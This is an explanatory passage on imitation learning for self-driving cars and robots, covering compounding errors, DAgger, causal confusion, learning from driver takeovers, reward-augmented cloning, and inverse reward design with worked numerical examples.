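A later version, which Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, did learn from a human driver. To supply the missing examples, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. Long straight stretches also made the network lose its ability to take bends, so Pomerleau kept a store of 200 scenes and replaced only 15 at a time, mostly ones the network already handled well. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, the network could steer the van at its top speed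 of 20 miles per hour.

The shifted images worked because simple geometry gives the right steering for a van a metre off centre. No such calculation shows what a driver would have done after pulling out too late in front of a faster car.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a drive has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the demonstrator meets, a cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. Until its first error, the policy is still in familiar situations, so the chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the policy may be somewhere the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. An error at the first step then costs *T*, an error at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

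ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ ε*T*²

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as ε*T*², which also holds if errors are more common at some steps than at others. They cite examples in which the cost grows with the square of *T*.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, the limit is 1,000, which is already the most a drive of 1,000 steps can reach, so the bound guarantees nothing. A car that makes an error on average once in 1,000 steps and never recovers would spend an average of 5 steps off course in a drive of 100 steps and 368 in a drive of 1,000, about 75 times as many in a drive ten times as long.

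### Asking the demonstrator about the policy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the missing examples by letting the policy drive:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

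After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

To see why this helps, let ε now be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations the policy itself reaches. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the demonstrator drives the whole route, then repeats it with the policy driving the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. Each extra step the policy drives adds at most *u*, and only if the two disagree, so it adds at most *u*ε on average. When the policy drives all *T* steps, the total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *u*ε*T*.

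If the demonstrator can correct any mistake at a cost of no more than 1, then *u* is 1 and the limit is ε*T*. With the same figures as before, the limit is 1 instead of 1,000, although DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant for the limited number of training rounds. The comparison also assumes that ε is 0.001 in both cases, but DAgger's error rate may be higher because it has to match the demonstrator in stranger situations.

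If one wrong action can send the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is again ε*T*². The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which is an error measure shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally lack this. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

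DAgger is harder to use with a person in a real car. The person has to show how they would steer while the policy is partly or fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) warn in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe. It is also likely to make the person's steering a worse example for the policy to learn from, because the car seems to respond to it late.

### Copying the last action

Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns when to brake from pictures taken inside a car. If a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, the light predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly. The network may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so fail to brake for a pedestrian.

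The driver's previous action is an equally misleading clue. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes for five seconds once a minute. The action changes only twice a minute, when the driver starts and stops braking, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right in 598 of every 600 frames. But a car with this policy would never start to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

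De Haan and colleagues tested it by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they displayed this action as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies matched unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. But the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, and some never did.

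They also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which the policy that did better on recordings drove worse. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the actions in unseen demonstrations better than one without them. When the two policies drove, the one with past positions covered just over half the distance the other did and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

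To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset to use. One way is to ask an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. The other is to let the policies drive and compare their returns, which requires the reward function that cloning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers still run into this problem. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes a network that inferred its car's past motion from how irrelevant objects shifted between frames. The resulting policy could not control a car effectively. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to planner designs that mix the car's own speed and movement with its view of the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) describes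 such shortcuts as an open challenge, noting that a system can drive competitively using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions.

Some tasks require memory of what has happened, so removing the past from the inputs is not always possible. *BPP* (2026) tests robots on seven such tasks. Other remedies keep the history but make it harder to misuse. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network towards what matters.

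More data may not be enough either. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained simulated robot arms on an endless supply of new demonstrations, which a program generated to resemble human movement. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did much better. Making fewer decisions may give errors fewer chances to build up. But they cite another study in which a policy that chose every action separately, using an out-of-date observation, did as well as one that committed to several actions, so the cause is still unclear.

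### Learning from a driver who takes over

When a supervisor takes the wheel only when necessary, their driving shows the car how to recover, and the timing of the takeover shows what they consider acceptable. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of information. It assumes that the supervisor leaves the car alone while it is driving well enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and hands back control once the car has recovered.

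Suppose the policy drives for 50 steps and a person then drives for 20. The method might label the policy's first 45 steps as good enough and its last five as bad, since the trouble began before the person reacted. It labels the person's 20 steps as actions to copy. The engineer chooses these cutoffs.

The method then fits a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the estimated cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, to three conditions:

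- good enough steps have a cost of 0 or less;
- bad steps have a cost above 0;
- during a takeover, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

The penalty for breaking a condition grows with the size of the error. For example, a bad step with an estimated cost of −0.3 adds 0.3 to the training loss. The policy always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

In simulated and real driving tasks with a human expert, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of the expert's control, about one minute in total. HG-DAgger also lets the person decide when to take over, but it trains only on what the person does while in control. Spencer and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way learns how to recover from bad situations but not how to avoid them.

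People do not always intervene consistently. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods that learn from interventions work well only when people are consistent, and that reaction times delay every takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model when people intervene, and train policies from a handful of takeovers. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an expert's action extra influence only where the system estimates that the expert's action was better than the policy's. All of these methods need someone to watch the car and react in time, which limits how dangerous the training situations can be.

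### Adding a simple reward to imitation

Human drivers rarely get into near-collisions, so recordings contain few examples of what to do in one. A written reward can cover these cases without any demonstrations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), researchers from Waymo, Google and Berkeley combined a reward with more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. The reward for each step is

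*R* = min(*c* − 1, 0) + clip(*e* − 1, −2, 0)

where *c* is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle and *e* is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative if the car has left it. The clip keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 40 centimetres from another vehicle loses 0.6, and a car half a metre off the road loses 1.5. A car at least a metre from both loses nothing.

The reward has no terms for progress, traffic lights or comfort, because imitation was supposed to take care of them. Training maximises

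expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

where λ sets the balance between the two. In familiar situations, both terms guide the policy. In situations missing from the recordings, the reward does most of the work.

To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which ten-second scenes would lead to a collision or near miss with Waymo's planner driving. They then trained four methods on the hardest 10% of scenes. A test counted as a failure if the car hit anything or left the road.

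| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, cloning plus the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method, and by 55% compared with plain cloning. Across all scenes, it did no better than imitation with practice. It also covered less distance, because the reward only penalized getting close to things, which encouraged the car to hold back. A small reward for progress corrected much of this without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the driving less safe, so the engineers still had to balance safety against progress by hand.

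The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined method, 15 happened because a replayed road user ran into the car when it was not where the human driver had been. Only 6 of 40 failures by the practised imitation method happened this way. Some of the combined method's failures might not have happened in real traffic.

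### Practice and overrated states

Inferring a reward does not by itself stop a policy from drifting, because the reward only scores behaviour and a program still has to work out how to drive. A policy trained only on recorded situations again gets no experience of recovering. If it can practise in a simulator or on a road, it experiences the results of its own mistakes and can earn more reward by correcting them. A planner with a good model of the car can also recover, by calculating a new path from wherever the car has ended up.

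The San Francisco results suggest that practice matters even without a written reward. The imitation method that included practice failed on 27% fewer of the hardest scenes than cloning did. It is related to GAIL, which uses a classifier's output as its reward. DAgger also corrects drift, without any reward, but it needs a demonstrator who can keep answering questions.

Practice also takes the policy into places where the learned reward may be wrong, and an optimiser tends to choose paths that the reward overrates. Suppose 100 paths are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The path with the highest learned reward is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 paths, the average rises to about 3.2, so a more thorough search finds larger errors. A cloned policy also makes mistakes in unfamiliar places,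 but it does not maximise a learned reward, so it does not favour overrated paths.

Some methods correct these errors during training. Maximum-entropy methods, for example, lower the reward for anything the policy does more often than the demonstrator. This correction stops when training ends, so if the learned reward for an object in a new environment is too high, it stays too high. Motional's TreeIRL planner limits the danger by using its learned score only to choose among paths that already do well on a hand-written reward.

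Learned rewards can also rely on false clues, as cloned policies do. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which this happened even when people had compared many movements.

### Replacing new objects with familiar ones

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) separates two ways a learned reward can fail on new objects. First, a person who carries coffee well away from a laptop may want to keep liquids away from anything water would damage, but a robot may learn only to avoid laptops. Second, even if the robot has learned the right preference for the objects in training, its reward may give an arbitrary value to a new object. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush may be meaningless for modelling clay.

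The method leaves the reward unchanged and alters its inputs. A language model, GPT-4o, first compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements, such as the shortest path, and describes what the person seems to want, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters new objects, the model identifies which ones matter for that purpose. The software then scores modelling clay as if it were the paintbrush, and treats an irrelevant object, such as a toothbrush, as a distraction.

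Amin and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They checked whether the reward gave a higher score to whichever of two movements a person with the stated goal would prefer. GIFT improved accuracy over the best alternative method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without first working out the person's purpose. Matching by appearance or wording treated the toothbrush and the paintbrush as similar.

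On a real Franka arm, GIFT also gave high scores to packing clay and storing a phone, after learning from other objects. But the system received a written description of every object, so the tests did not cover mistakes in recognising objects from camera images. GIFT also has no way to abstain when the language model's output is uncertain. It would probably treat a new danger unrelated to the inferred purpose, such as a lit candle beside the backpack, as a distraction.

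### Treating a written reward as evidence

Rewards that people write can fail in unfamiliar places too. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she hadn't considered, and drives straight across it because her reward has no penalty for lava.

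Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should not take the written reward literally. It should treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the kinds of places she had in mind. Let *v* be the weights she wrote and *w* a possible set of true weights. Let φ(*v*) be the average feature totals that the robot collects on her own map when it follows *v*. The probability that *w* is what she wants is then

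P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β*w*·φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

where P(*w*) is the probability before seeing her reward and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β*w*·φ(*v*′)) over all the rewards *v*′ that she could have written. The formula favours weights under which her reward produces better behaviour than the alternatives would have.

Suppose she could have written only two rewards. The one she chose leads the robot around the grass, and the other leads it across three squares of grass. The paths are otherwise equally good. The true weight on grass is at first equally likely to be −1 or 0, and β is 1. The evidence term is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) = 0.95 for a weight of −1 and 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 for a weight of 0. The probability that she dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to 66%.

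Her map has no lava, so the total for lava is zero whatever reward she writes. Her choice of reward therefore leaves every possible lava weight as likely as it was before.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a short cut crosses two squares of lava and saves four steps that cost 0.1 each. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10, it averages zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several plausible sets of weights and choose the path with the best worst case:

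maximise over paths: sum over steps of (smallest value of *w*·φ(*s*) among the sampled weights *w*)

In the worst case, the short cut costs 20 and the detour costs 0.4, so the robot goes round.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had lava, which covered 5% of each. A robot that literally followed the written reward often entered the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it when the features identified each type of terrain. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot that used inverse reward design headed for the real target, where both sensors agreed.

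In harder tests, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. Inverse reward design still worked well when the reward was calculated directly from the measurements. It did much worse when the designer's reward used labels from a classifier that marked every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain the weights were. The method also fails if no reward under consideration can penalise lava. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain is described by its colour values, a weighted sum of red, green and blue is unlikely to match what the designer wants.

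A cautious robot also misses unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold, and in the extreme case may do nothing. The worst-case calculation has to compare each path with a reference point. If that point is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there whenever its estimates vary too much. Comparing paths with typical behaviour on the training map worked better in the researchers' tests, but they think this was because the training and test maps were so similar.

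They propose that the robot ask the designer about anything unfamiliar. A slow robot in a garden could wait for the answer, but a car on a motorway at 25 metres per second might have only a few seconds to decide whether a dark shape ahead is a plastic bag or a piece of metal. If it brakes hard for every object it cannot identify, the vehicle behind may hit it.
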